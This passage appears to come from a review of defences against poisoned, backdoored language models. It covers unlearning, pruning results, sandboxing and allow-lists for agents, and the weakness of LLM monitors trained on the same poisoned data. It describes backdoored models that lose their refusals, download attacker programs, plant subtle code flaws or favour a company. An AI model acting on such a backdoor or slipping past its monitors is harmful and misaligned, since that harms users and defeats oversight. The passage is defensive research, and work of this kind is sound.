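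*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* reverses training on the examples it has identified as poison, which makes the model less likely to reproduce them. This reduced the poison's effects while largely preserving the quality of the model's summaries. But the method needs the poisoned examples, and the experiments used small fine-tuning datasets.

Removing a backdoor is harder when its trigger is unknown. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) investigates whether unlearning can extend to unidentified triggers. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes using a dummy backdoor to remove an unknown one. The method relies on internal mechanisms that the two share, so it would help against a poisoned web corpus only if backdoors from pretraining shared those mechanisms too.

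Deleting parts of the network is a poor defence against backdoors. Hughes and colleagues removed half of their backdoored models' attention heads, the components that relate different parts of a text to one another. This reduced the success rate of backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests from 21% to about 10%, but the models' scores on a general knowledge test also fell by about a quarter. For backdoors that make a model's answers negative, removing 90% of the network raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81% and reduced knowledge scores to the level of guessing.

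Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiments suggest that training directly against the misbehaviour is more promising if the developer can guess what it is. The developer would still have trouble confirming that the repair had worked, because a backdoor can remain in the model after tests stop detecting it.

Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to limit what an agent can do. Whatever the trigger, their backdoor is harmful only if the agent's command actually runs. They suggest several controls on agents, but didn't test them against their backdoor:

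- A sandbox isolates the agent from the rest of the computer.
- Least privilege gives it access only to the files and tools it needs for the task.
- An allow-list permits only approved commands.
- For risky commands, a person has to confirm, or a separate classifier has to approve the command before it runs.

A sandbox that can reach only approved addresses should stop the agent from downloading the attacker's program, even if nobody knows that the model is poisoned. Where the task allows a strict rule, it is safer than a confirmation prompt, because people may approve a harmful command out of habit.

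A language model that screens an agent's commands may have learned from the same poisoned pages as the agent if both were trained on the same public data. A fixed rule doesn't have this weakness. Choosing a monitor from a different laboratory wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem, since at least two leading laboratories use Common Crawl. Giving the monitor only the commands, not the text that led to them, would at least keep most triggers out of its input.

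These controls can't stop every kind of harm. A coding agent that adds a subtle flaw to a program is doing something its user has authorised, so reviewers have to catch the flaw in the code. A chatbot that favours one company takes no action that a sandbox could block.
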